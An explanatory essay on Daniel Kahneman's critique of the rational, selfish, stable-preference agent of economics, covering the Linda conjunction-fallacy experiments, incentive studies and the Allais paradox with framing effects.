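# Kahneman's Critique of Homo Economicus: Rationality, Self-Interest and Stable Preferences

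## The economic agent Kahneman objected to

Homo economicus, or economic man, is the usual name for the agent of standard economic theory, whom economists assume to be rational, self-interested and stable in his preferences. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) read about this agent in the early 1970s, in a report by the economist Bruno Frey on the psychological assumptions of economics. Kahneman recalled in *A Psychological Perspective on Economics* (2003) that the report's first or second sentence described the agent as rational and selfish, with tastes that do not change. This startled him because he had been trained as a psychologist "not to believe a word of it". Thirty years later he looked through some introductory textbooks and found that economics still rested on all three assumptions.

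Kahneman made the objection as an outsider to economics. In 2002 he shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics, largely for work he had done with Amos Tversky, who died in 1996. He has since often been called the founder of behavioural economics, which applies the concepts and methods of psychology to economic problems, but he declined the title. "I do not even consider myself to be an economist at all," he said in Herfeld's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman*, held in 2014, and he named the economist Richard Thaler as the founding father instead. According to a profile by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he also credited any economics in his work to his collaborators, including Thaler and Jack Knetsch. Starmer and Sugden (2025) point out in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics* that even his Nobel lecture hardly mentions economics.

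Kahneman was asking whether economic man is a true description of people, which is a psychologist's question, and he did not think he had to offer economists a replacement. He told Herfeld that for psychologists, science consists in making discoveries, and theory comes second. Many economists would answer that they never meant economic man as a description. Much of the quarrel comes from that difference, so it helps to state the three assumptions exactly before looking at any experiment.

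### Rationality

Economists use "rational" in a narrower and more technical sense than the everyday one of "sensible". To them, a rational person maximises subjective expected utility, which Kahneman divides into von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences and Bayesian beliefs.

The preferences take their name from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s set out rules for choosing among gambles. Preferences must be complete, so that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent. They must be transitive: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Further rules cover how preferences behave when gambles combine. If someone obeys them all, it is possible to attach a number to each outcome, its utility, such that he always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of a gamble, multiply the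 utility of each outcome by its probability and add up:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Suppose a man has $10,000 and his utility for wealth is its square root. Someone offers him a coin-toss bet that would either gain him $4,400 or lose him $3,600. Winning would leave him with $14,400, which has a utility of 120, and losing would leave him with $6,400, which has a utility of 80. At even odds, the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 80 = 100. Keeping his $10,000 also has a utility of 100, so he is indifferent, even though the bet would earn him $400 on average. If the prize were a dollar lower, he would turn the bet down. He is cautious because, with a square-root utility, each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before.

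Beliefs enter through the probabilities. A Bayesian holds degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and revises them on new evidence by Bayes's rule. Suppose the man knows that the coin is biased to win for him either three times in four or one time in four, and he thinks the two equally likely. His chance of winning is still one half, so he is still indifferent. He then watches a practice toss, and it wins. A win was three times as probable if the coin favours him, so he should now give that possibility a probability of 0.75. His chance of winning the next toss rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, the expected utility of the bet rises to 105, and he should take it.

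Rationality in this sense means coherence among an agent's preferences and beliefs, and it does not specify what the agent should want. Kahneman thought the definition too demanding, because no finite mind could keep all its beliefs and preferences consistent, and also too permissive, because a perfectly consistent person may still behave foolishly.

Kahneman told Herfeld that he and Tversky had always found expected utility appealing as a norm, and that it is better to satisfy its requirements than not. But he objected to economists using a logic of choice to describe how people actually choose. He granted that no economist seriously believes everyone is rational all the time. Economists treat rationality as an approximation, hoping that mistakes become rare when a lot is at stake or that market competition eliminates them.

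### Selfishness

A strictly selfish agent cares only about his own payoff. If each outcome is written as a pair, with his money first and a stranger's second, he is indifferent between ($5, $5) and ($5, $0) and prefers ($6, $0) to both. He isn't spiteful either, and would not pay even a cent to reduce the stranger's money.

Not all economists assume such strict self-interest. In *Behavioral Economics* (2016), Thaler defines homo economicus as primarily self-interested but allows for some altruism, especially toward friends and family. Foka-Kavalieraki and Hatzis (2010), in *Rational After All*, a defence of rational choice theory, go further and count other people's interests whenever the agent cares about them. Looser definitions are harder to contradict, because an agent who pursues whatever he cares about could be entirely selfish or entirely selfless. Experiments with money and strangers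 can test the strict version, and arguably Thaler's, since the altruism he allows for is least likely to extend to strangers.

### Unchanging tastes

The phrase "stable preferences" has two senses that are easy to confuse. One is stability over time, meaning that a person will prefer next year what he prefers this year. Foka-Kavalieraki and Hatzis use this sense when they include stable preferences over time in their account of the perfectly rational individual.

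Kahneman chose the other sense, which he came to through a puzzle about diagrams. Economists draw a person's tastes as an indifference map, a chart whose curves join the combinations of two goods that the person likes equally well. These charts looked odd to Kahneman for years before he realized that they don't mark what the person already has. Economists leave this out because they assume reference-independence, which means that preferences between final states do not depend on what one has now.

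Suppose a woman who has neither of two jobs would choose the one with higher pay over the one with longer holidays. Reference-independence implies that she must still prefer the better-paid job after a year in the other, ignoring the inconvenience of moving and anything she has learned about the work. A psychologist would expect the year to matter because the long holidays have become her reference point, the state (usually the present one) from which a person judges outcomes as gains or losses. Moving would bring a gain in pay and a loss in free time. Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, may well keep her where she is. She might equally have stayed in the better-paid job had she started there. Kahneman and Tversky built reference points and loss aversion into prospect theory, their descriptive theory of risky choice.

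Preferences can be stable in either sense without being stable in the other. A man who loved jazz at twenty and opera at fifty has changed his tastes, but his preferences need not have depended at either age on which records he already owned. The woman with the two jobs may follow the same rule all her life, counting losses more heavily than gains, and still violate reference-independence whenever her position changes.

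### Where economic man came from

Homo economicus is usually traced to John Stuart Mill. In an essay written around 1830 and later included in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), Mill defined political economy as a science that treats man solely as a being who desires wealth and can judge which means will get it. He allowed only two other motives, dislike of work and the wish to enjoy costly things now, because, he argued, they work against the pursuit of wealth everywhere.

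Mill acknowledged more candidly than many who came after him that political economy rests on an "arbitrary definition of man", just as geometry rests on a definition of a line as having length but no breadth. He wrote that no political economist was ever so absurd as to think real people fit the definition. He used it because he thought causes that act together have to be studied one at a time. Astronomers, for example, had to know the separate laws of the forces that pull a planet inward and carry it onward before they could explain its path. In Mill's view, economists should first work out what the desire for wealth would do alone, then correct the result wherever other motives interfere. He also restricted the method to areas of life where wealth is the acknowledged main object.

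Mill's economic man is therefore a much more modest assumption than the agent in Frey's sentence. Mill restricted the assumption to a limited field and instructed those who used it to correct it. It also did not include maximising expected utility. That idea comes from a separate line of work, which began with the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Bernoulli proposed that people value a gamble by the expected utility of the states of wealth it could lead to, much as in the coin example above.

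The meaning of "utility" has changed. For the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, it meant pleasure and pain, which he thought both govern what we do and show what we ought to do. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes how economists kept this usage through the nineteenth century and then gradually gave it up. In the modern usage, utility is the weight an outcome carries in a decision. Economists infer it from people's choices and then use it to explain those choices. One argument for the change is that nobody can observe or measure another person's pleasure. A second is that nobody needs to, since a rational person who wants pleasure will choose whatever brings him most of it, and his choices already contain the information. The second argument assumes rationality, so any evidence against rationality weakens it.

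Earlier economists knew that people did not behave this way. Thaler collects passages in which Adam Smith described overconfidence, the tendency to feel losses more than gains, and the weak appeal of distant pleasures. He also notes that Irving Fisher, who gave economics its first modern theory of saving, did not believe that people behaved as the theory described. Thaler conjectures that economists lost this good psychology when they made their subject more mathematical after the Second World War, and that rational models became standard because they were the easiest to solve. This fits Kahneman's explanation of why the assumptions have lasted.

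### Why economists keep him

Complaints about economic man are old. Critics charged that economics takes man to be "selfish and money-grubbing" and a "lightning calculator of pleasures and pains", the latter a gibe by the economist Thorstein Veblen. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman gave the reply that many economists have relied on since. He did not deny that people are otherwise, but argued that this doesn't matter because the test of a theory is whether its predictions come true.

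Friedman's best-known illustration is an expert billiard player. One could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he makes them as if he knew the mathematics of angles and momentum and could work out the formulas instantly. He doesn't actually do this, but he would not be an expert unless he somehow reached much the same result. Friedman argued that businesses are in the same position. A firm may set its prices by habit or guesswork, but if the result is far from what would maximise its returns, it will lose money and eventually close. The firms that survive therefore behave as if they had calculated how to maximise their returns.

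Thaler fairly replies that Friedman picked an expert, while economists apply the theory to everyone, including people saving for retirement, who get one attempt and little practice. Even experts don't always reach the best result when the problem is hard. If chess grandmasters played perfectly, every game between them would have the same result, but their results vary. Kahneman was also unimpressed by the argument from survival. He told Herfeld that markets eliminate errors slowly, and that in the meantime people get paid, often very well, for making mistakes that nobody has yet discovered.

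Friedman's test can also count against the standard model. If a theory is judged by its predictions, then an experiment in which people do something other than what it predicts is evidence against it, and its defenders cannot dismiss the result by saying that the assumptions were never meant to be realistic. They can still argue that the experiment falls outside the theory's scope. Friedman wanted economists to test a hypothesis on the class of phenomena it is designed to explain. In his own example, the simple law of falling bodies works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather, and nobody rejects the law for that reason. Defenders of the standard model have usually likened a student answering a hypothetical question in a classroom to the feather, because the stakes are low and the student has no chance to learn. This reply deserves consideration each time, but it is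 a factual claim that experimenters can test by raising the stakes or studying real markets.

The other reason for keeping economic man is convenience, and here Kahneman largely agreed with the economists. He wrote that the assumptions are in the theory because they make analysis tractable. In an interview with Tom Nunlist, he explained that an economist can ask how a market will behave if everyone acts the same way, but that predicting the market becomes virtually impossible once there are many kinds of people with differing degrees of rationality. In the published version of his Nobel lecture, Kahneman conceded that psychologists have nothing to match the elegance and precision of the formal models, though he added that this was only another way of calling those models unrealistic.

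The economists Starmer and Sugden think Kahneman drew the line between the disciplines too sharply. They argue that many economists who write down a utility function are using a flexible way to represent the considerations that might move a reasonable person, without assuming perfect rationality. That seems true of many working economists, but less obviously true of the textbooks Kahneman looked through.

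### Telling the assumptions apart

The three assumptions are logically separate, but Frey's sentence runs them together, and much of the popular writing against economic man treats a refutation of one as a refutation of all. Imagine a woman who values a dollar in a stranger's pocket at half a dollar in her own. Offered either $10 for herself or $8 each for herself and the stranger, she compares 10 with 8 + 4 = 12 and shares. She does so every time, but would stop if the stranger's portion fell below $4. Her preferences are complete and transitive and she maximises, but she isn't selfish. Foka-Kavalieraki and Hatzis likewise defend the theory by arguing that a rational person can have strong preferences for altruism, dignity or morality, and will trade them off against other things she wants.

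A selfish person can still be irrational. Suppose a man cares about no one's money but his own, and prefers investment A to B, B to C, and C to A. If he starts with B, he would pay a small fee to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. He would then have the investment he started with, minus three fees.

Stability of tastes over time is separate from coherence, since someone whose tastes change over the years may still choose consistently at any given moment. Reference-independence is closer to rationality. Kahneman remarked that one can view it as an aspect of rationality, since a sensible person deciding about money should consider the wealth he will end up with.

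Separating these assumptions matters for interpreting evidence, because economists infer preferences from choices, and a surprising choice does not show which assumption it violates. Someone who turns down free money may have misunderstood the offer, or he may care about something besides money. Defenders of the standard model tend to choose the second explanation, which keeps the assumption of rationality but gives up selfishness. Kahneman saw this as a habit of method and associated it above all with Gary Becker, the Chicago economist who extended rational choice theory to the family and to addiction. Becker assumes that people are rational, and when they seem not to be, he concludes that he has learned something new about their utility function. Kahneman told Herfeld that this resembled the way old astronomers kept the earth at the centre of the universe by adding another small circle,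 an epicycle, each time a planet strayed from its predicted path.

The comparison is a little unfair to Becker. A taste for generosity is not an epicycle if it leads to further predictions that someone then tests, such as that the woman in the example will share less often when sharing costs her more. The comparison is fair when an economist adds a new taste after every surprise and never uses it to make a prediction that could turn out wrong.

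### Whether choices serve the chooser

A person with coherent preferences, concern only for himself and tastes that never changed might still make choices that were bad for him. *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption*, an essay Kahneman wrote in the 1990s, distinguishes two ways of judging rationality. Economists and decision theorists use logical criteria, which concern only whether beliefs and preferences are consistent with one another. Ordinary people use substantive criteria, such as whether a person's decisions "serve or damage the agent's interests". Kahneman wrote that applying a substantive criterion requires an evaluation of outcomes that is independent of the preferences behind the choice.

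Addiction was his standard example. In Becker's theory, an addict can be fully rational if he weighed the later consequences at the start and accepted them. The theory does not allow for him to regret the choice later. Kahneman was willing to call such a person both rational and a fool, alluding to the economist Amartya Sen's phrase "rational fools". Kahneman preferred to call good decisions "reasonable". He admitted to Herfeld that he could not define the word properly, but he thought it had to include some respect for how one's future self will look back on the choice.

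Whether people choose what is good for them is a separate question from the other three. A generous person can give in ways she is later glad of or in ways that ruin her, and someone with muddled preferences may end up with a good life by luck. The question also bears most directly on policy, because the assumption of rationality supports the view that nobody needs protecting from the consequences of their own choices. If coherent people can reliably choose what is bad for them, that view needs other support.

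Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings while it lasts. Kahneman and colleagues proposed experienced utility as the measure only where a separate value judgement makes it the relevant one, and did not claim that pleasure is all that matters. It is plausibly the right measure for a painful medical procedure but not for the decision to have children. A broader pair of terms, not Kahneman's, also covers standards other than pleasure. A person's perceived interest is what he takes to be good for him when he chooses, and his real interest is what is in fact good for him by some stated standard. Without a stated standard, anyone who dislikes another person's choice could call it a mistake.

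## Rational beliefs: the Linda problem

An agent who maximises expected utility has to assign a probability to each outcome, so his beliefs must obey the laws of probability. The best-known evidence that people break even the simplest of these laws comes from a question about a fictional woman called Linda.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told students that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had majored in philosophy, and as a student she had worried about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including one that she was a bank teller and another that she was both a bank teller and an active feminist. Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89 per cent ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller.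 So did 85 per cent of a group of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and related subjects.

Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the overlap once both statements were on the same list. When people didn't, the two psychologists tried a series of "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make it obvious. They began by cutting the list to the two statements and asking 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia which was more probable. A large majority (85 per cent) again chose the feminist bank teller.

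A simple count shows why this has to be wrong. Take 100 women who fit the description and suppose that ten of them are bank tellers. Each of the ten either is active in the feminist movement or is not. If eight are, the hundred women include ten bank tellers and eight feminist bank tellers. If all ten are, the two numbers are equal. No way of dividing the ten produces eleven feminist bank tellers. In symbols, with T for bank teller and F for feminist:

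P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F)

The last term cannot be less than zero, so P(T and F) can never exceed P(T). This result, the conjunction rule, holds no matter how well Linda's description fits a feminist. It also holds in several rival theories of belief that drop other parts of standard probability theory.

### Answering an easier question

Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how much Linda resembled each description. They had asked another 88 students to rank the statements purely by resemblance, and 85 per cent put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller next and the bank teller last. In the main study, the average rankings by probability matched the rankings by resemblance almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.98. Ranking resemblance this way is reasonable, because a detail that fits Linda makes a description more like her. But each added detail excludes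 some possibilities, so it can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. When the researchers left out the portrait and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed this rule.

Kahneman later treated this as an example of a general habit called attribute substitution. People who face a difficult question "sometimes answer an easier one instead", in a phrase that Starmer and Sugden quote. Few people know how to work out the probability that Linda is a bank teller, but anyone can tell at once whether she seems like one.

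In *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), the published version of his Nobel lecture, Kahneman explained the habit by dividing thought into two kinds. Intuitive thought, or System 1, is fast, automatic and effortless. Deliberate thought, or System 2, is slow and takes effort, but it can follow a rule. It also monitors intuition, but only loosely. His example was a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. The answer is 5 cents. Half of a group of Princeton students got it wrong, though they could have caught the error by checking for a few seconds.

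Kahneman did not think intuition was generally poor. With enough practice, a chess master can see a mate in three while walking past the board. But Tversky and Kahneman found that experience did not protect doctors from this error. They gave hospital physicians cases such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank symptoms by how likely she was to have them. Shortness of breath is typical in such a patient, and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five such cases, an average of 91 per cent of the physicians ranked the typical and unusual symptoms together as more likely than the unusual one alone. When the researchers showed another group of doctors that they had made the same error, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and they did not defend their answers.

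Statistical training helped only when the question made the overlap obvious. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated just the two statements about Linda, 36 per cent made the error. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that training does not change the intuitive impression but helps people see that the rule overrides it. Untrained students often accepted the rule when someone explained it but still saw no great problem with their answer, and one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

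### What the question means

That remark points to the main objection, which is that the students may have made no mistake because they were giving a reasonable answer to a different question. In ordinary speech "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and Linda is certainly more believable as a feminist bank teller than as a bank teller with no other qualities. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, Kahneman's best-known critic, pressed this objection with his colleague Ralph Hertwig. Gigerenzer also disputed the standard used to judge the students. On a strict frequentist view, only repeatable events such as coin tosses have probabilities. It then makes no sense to speak of the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller, so the students' answers could not have broken a law of probability.

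Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated part of this. They considered whether students who saw the two statements together took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To discourage that reading, they had a new group rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. With the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the figure was 57 per cent. They also conceded that if someone asks what Linda is up to these days, "feminist bank teller" may be the better reply, because it says more and is only a little less likely to be true. They did not think their students had understood the question this way.

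Their best evidence on this point was a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The experimenters rolled it 20 times, and a student won $25 if the sequence he had chosen turned up on successive rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. Nobody should bet on the longer sequence, because whenever it appears the shorter one must appear too. But green is the more common colour, so the extra green makes the sequence look more typical of the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence.

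This problem does not use the words "probable" or "and", and rolls of a die are repeatable events, so it answers the objections about both language and single events. But when another group of students read an argument for each answer, 76 per cent chose the correct argument. Arguments were less effective in the Linda problem, where 65 per cent of the 58 students who read both sides found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

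Gigerenzer's more constructive claim was that people reason much better about numbers of cases. Tversky and Kahneman had already found this effect themselves. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second percentage cannot be higher than the first, but 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure for it. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made this error. The figure fell to 11 per cent among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

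Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) recount the argument in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. Gigerenzer proposed that using frequencies could reduce and even eliminate errors of judgement in general. He and Hertwig then asked people about 200 women like Linda, and the error disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that anyone who estimates both numbers can see that one group lies inside the other. They gave the two questions to separate groups of students, and the error came back. On average, students asked for the number of "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher figure than those asked for the number of bank tellers.

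Hertwig suspected that the ambiguity of the word "and" contributed to the result. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone who is a friend or a colleague, and a student might read "bank tellers and active feminists" in the same way. He tested this in Munich with groups of 30 students, who made their estimates out of 1,000 women. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Almost a third of the students who saw the ambiguous phrase had asked the experimenter what it meant.

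### Kahneman and Hertwig work together

Kahneman and Hertwig designed three experiments together instead of exchanging more replies, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers arbitrating and collecting the data. Kahneman granted that "and" can be ambiguous, but he thought "who are" gave the answer away because it made it nearly explicit that feminist bank tellers are a subgroup. Hertwig offered the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as covering all the feminists. He predicted that this wording would eliminate the error, but Kahneman disagreed.

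Each participant estimated the size of just one of the critical groups, out of 100 women like Linda. In two of the experiments, participants also made estimates for unrelated categories, such as high school teachers. The table gives the averages, along with those from a replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*.

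| Wording | Experiment 1 (one unrelated category) | Experiment 2 (none) | Experiment 3 (five) | Replication (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman was right in Experiments 1 and 3, where the clumsy phrase worked exactly like plain "and". Hertwig was right in Experiment 2, a result Kahneman said was a complete surprise. Afterwards, Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one of the causes of the error and had mattered less in Experiments 1 and 3. Kahneman accepted that they had found conditions in which people resist judging by resemblance, and that there might be others.

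They still disagreed about why the unrelated categories mattered so much. Kahneman thought that people with other categories to compare matched Linda against stereotypes, while people given a single category were free to attend to the wording. Hertwig noticed that adding five categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers by a third but barely changed the estimate for the clumsy phrase. An experimenter could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing what else to ask about. Hertwig also distrusted any test of consistency in which no participant answers both questions, because nobody in such a test contradicts himself. That is true, but the questions were assigned at random, so the same people would presumably have given inconsistent answers if asked each question on a different day.

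The replication removes much of the reason for Kahneman's concession. Chandrashekar and colleagues recruited 1,032 people online and did not ask them about unrelated categories. About 250 people saw each wording, compared with about 96 in Experiment 2. In the replication, the clumsy phrase nearly doubled the estimate, just as "and" did. Either Experiment 2 was a fluke or its Ohio State University students read more carefully than people working online.

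The same study's results for a second character, James, gave Kahneman less support. James is a college dropout from a bohemian family, and participants estimated how many people like him are Republicans, or Republicans and artists. The combined description got slightly lower estimates than "Republicans" alone, as the conjunction rule requires. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that James seemed much less typical of an artist than Linda did of a feminist. That explanation fits the theory of resemblance, but they thought of it after seeing the result.

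The error is therefore real, but how often people make it depends a good deal on the story. Tversky and Kahneman never claimed to have measured how common it is, because they designed their problems to produce it. Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026), in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, still describe its cognitive roots as unclear, and use simple visual tasks because stories leave so much room for interpretation.

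### Raising the stakes

In the bet on the die, the chance to win real money did not improve students' choices. Of those who could win the $25 prize, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, against 62 per cent of those who only imagined it. This counts against the reply many economists would make, that people get such questions wrong because nothing depends on the answer. But much less than $25 depended on the choice. The shorter sequence has about one chance in eight of turning up in 20 rolls and the longer one about one in twelve, so the wrong choice cost a student only about a dollar on average.

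Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) got a different result with the Linda problem itself. They report in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* that a mild incentive made the error significantly less common than in the original experiment. The error became much rarer still when participants could consult one another, especially in groups of three. They doubt that it matters much for real economic decisions. A reward may work here partly because people infer from it that the question has a right answer, which the student who thought he was giving his opinion had not realised.

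Taken together, studies show that paying participants improves their performance modestly. Yechiam and Zeif's *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection* combined experiments with 2,836 people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles like the one about the bat and ball. Payment raised scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. *Behavioral economics enhancers*, a review of several meta-analyses, also reports that rewards and losses improve performance and judgement by a small but robust amount.

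Most of these experiments paid small sums, and an economist could fairly ask what would happen with much larger ones. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further. Some students, chosen at random, could earn a bonus of $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than a month's income for the typical participant. The tasks were the Cognitive Reflection Test, a logic puzzle about turning over cards, a test of whether an irrelevant number sways people's estimates, and a problem about updating a probability. They did not include the Linda problem, so the results bear on it only by analogy.

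The probability problem is the closest to the Linda problem. In one version, 1 per cent of the women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80 per cent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of women without it. Among 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer would test positive, along with about 950 of the 9,900 without it. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore about 80 in 1,030, or 7.8 per cent. Most people guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is.

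The students spent about 40 per cent longer on each question when offered the large bonus, but their answers improved little. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, the share of correct answers rose from 38 to about 48 per cent. On the other tasks, Enke and colleagues could not distinguish any improvement from chance, and between 40 and 90 per cent of answers were still wrong. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected performance to improve by a quarter when the bonus rose from nothing to the small sum, and by another quarter when it rose from the small sum to the large one.

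Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps when a person only has to distrust his first answer, as with the bat and ball problem, but helps much less when he doesn't know how to approach the problem. Their figures also support Gigerenzer. Across all levels of pay, 11 per cent of answers to the probability problems were roughly right when the problem gave percentages, and 26 per cent when it gave numbers of people with a diagram. Restating the problem improved the answers more than multiplying the bonus by a hundred did. High stakes do change behaviour in some bargaining games, but a bargainer is deciding what to accept, and may know what his choices are worth.

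The economist's reply therefore holds only in a weaker form. Financial incentives alone remove few errors of this kind. Discussion with others may remove more, as Charness and colleagues found, and people often make important economic decisions after talking to someone else.

### From beliefs to economic behaviour

Someone whose probabilities break the conjunction rule cannot be maximising expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman drew this conclusion themselves, and added that such errors do not undermine the rules of probability as a standard of good reasoning. For an economist who judges theories by their predictions, the error matters only if it changes what people buy, sell or plan.

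One of their other experiments suggests how it could. In 1982 they asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood with that many deaths. The typical estimate was 2.2 per cent for any flood and 3.1 per cent for one caused by a Californian earthquake. A risk-neutral buyer with these beliefs would pay up to $22 for a policy that paid $1,000 if any such flood occurred, but up to $31 for one that paid the same amount only if a Californian earthquake caused the flood. An insurer could therefore charge more by offering only the policy that covers fewer floods.

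Professionals made the same kind of error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, one group of participants, most of them analysts, estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Their typical answer was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations, and typically answered 0.47 per cent. A firm that plans around vivid scenarios could easily prepare for the wrong dangers.

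Whether this happens in a real market depends on things the Linda problem leaves out. A broker who shows the buyer both policies side by side, or a rival who sells the broader one for $25, may prevent the buyer's mistake. The conjunction rule is also a very low standard for beliefs. Someone who is certain that Linda is a feminist bank teller satisfies it as long as he is equally certain that she is a bank teller, but he could still lose a lot of money betting on that belief.

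The error is unrelated to selfishness or the stability of tastes. It also doesn't show whether people's preferences are coherent when they have nothing to estimate. To test that, an experimenter has to state every probability and see whether changing only the wording changes the choice.

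## Consistent choice: the disease problem

People can break the rules of expected utility even when they know every probability. The French economist Maurice Allais demonstrated this in 1952 with two choices between lotteries, and he thought that people who broke the rules were being reasonable. Kahneman considered experiments in which the lotteries stay the same and only their description changes more damaging to the rational-agent model.

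### Allais's problem

Kahneman and Tversky used a simplified version of Allais's problem in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. The first choice is between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. At the time, 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for a typical family. Most people take the 3,000. The second choice keeps the prizes and divides both probabilities by four, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Most people now try for the 4,000.

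No utility function can produce this pair of choices. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero, since the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The first choice then means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

and the second means that

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. Someone who makes both choices cannot be maximising expected utility, no matter how cautious he is or how little he cares about the extra 1,000.

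The pattern also appears when people play for money. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, offered students either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45, and told them that one in ten would play for real. Seventy-eight per cent chose the sure $30. When another group chose between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, only 42 per cent preferred the smaller prize, although both probabilities had simply been divided by four. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, put the choices from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated 12 of the 13 contrasts between choices that Kahneman and Tversky had reported.

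Allais's own lotteries had much larger prizes. The first choice was between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of 100 million, a 10 per cent chance of 500 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Economists now mostly treat the problem as evidence of how people behave, but Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, argues that Allais was asking whether a rational man should follow expected utility. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the American economist Paul Samuelson readily gave up expected utility as an account of real people and defended it only as a standard. Allais gave two reasons for thinking that a rational man need not follow it.

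Allais's first reason was that a prudent person values certainty. If he gambles in the first choice, he may end up with nothing when he could have had a fortune for certain. In the second choice he will probably get nothing whatever he does, so he may as well try for the bigger prize. Allais's other reason was that chances can complement one another, as goods do. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one. Similarly, an 80 per cent chance of 3,000 may be worth more when the remaining 20 per cent also pays 3,000, because together they make a certainty. Expected utility theory rules this out, since it values each chance separately and adds up the results.

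Allais also described a man who accepts an almost certain gain and refuses a gamble that would almost certainly ruin him, although the gamble is worth far more on average. "Who could claim that such a man is irrational?" he asked, in Clark's translation in *Allais Paradox*. He thought the theory's rule could have implications that were "quite irrational in certain psychological situations", according to a passage Szpiro quotes in *A Million for Sure*.

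### One lottery, two descriptions

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman tried a third version, a two-stage game. There is a 75 per cent chance that the game ends at the first stage and the player wins nothing. If he gets through, he receives either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45, but he has to choose between them before the game starts. Choosing the $30 therefore gives him a 25 per cent chance of winning it, and choosing the $45 gives him a chance of 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. These are the same lotteries in which 42 per cent had preferred the smaller prize, but in the two-stage game 74 per cent preferred it.

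Most players chose as expected utility theory requires. If the game ends at the first stage, a player's choice makes no difference, and if it continues, he faces the original choice between $30 and a gamble, so he should choose as he would have chosen originally. The statistician Leonard Savage had defended the theory by redescribing Allais's lotteries so that people could see this argument. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman agreed that people follow the rule when the description makes it obvious. But people ignore the rule when the description hides it, and a theory that considers only the lotteries, and not how they are described, cannot explain the difference.

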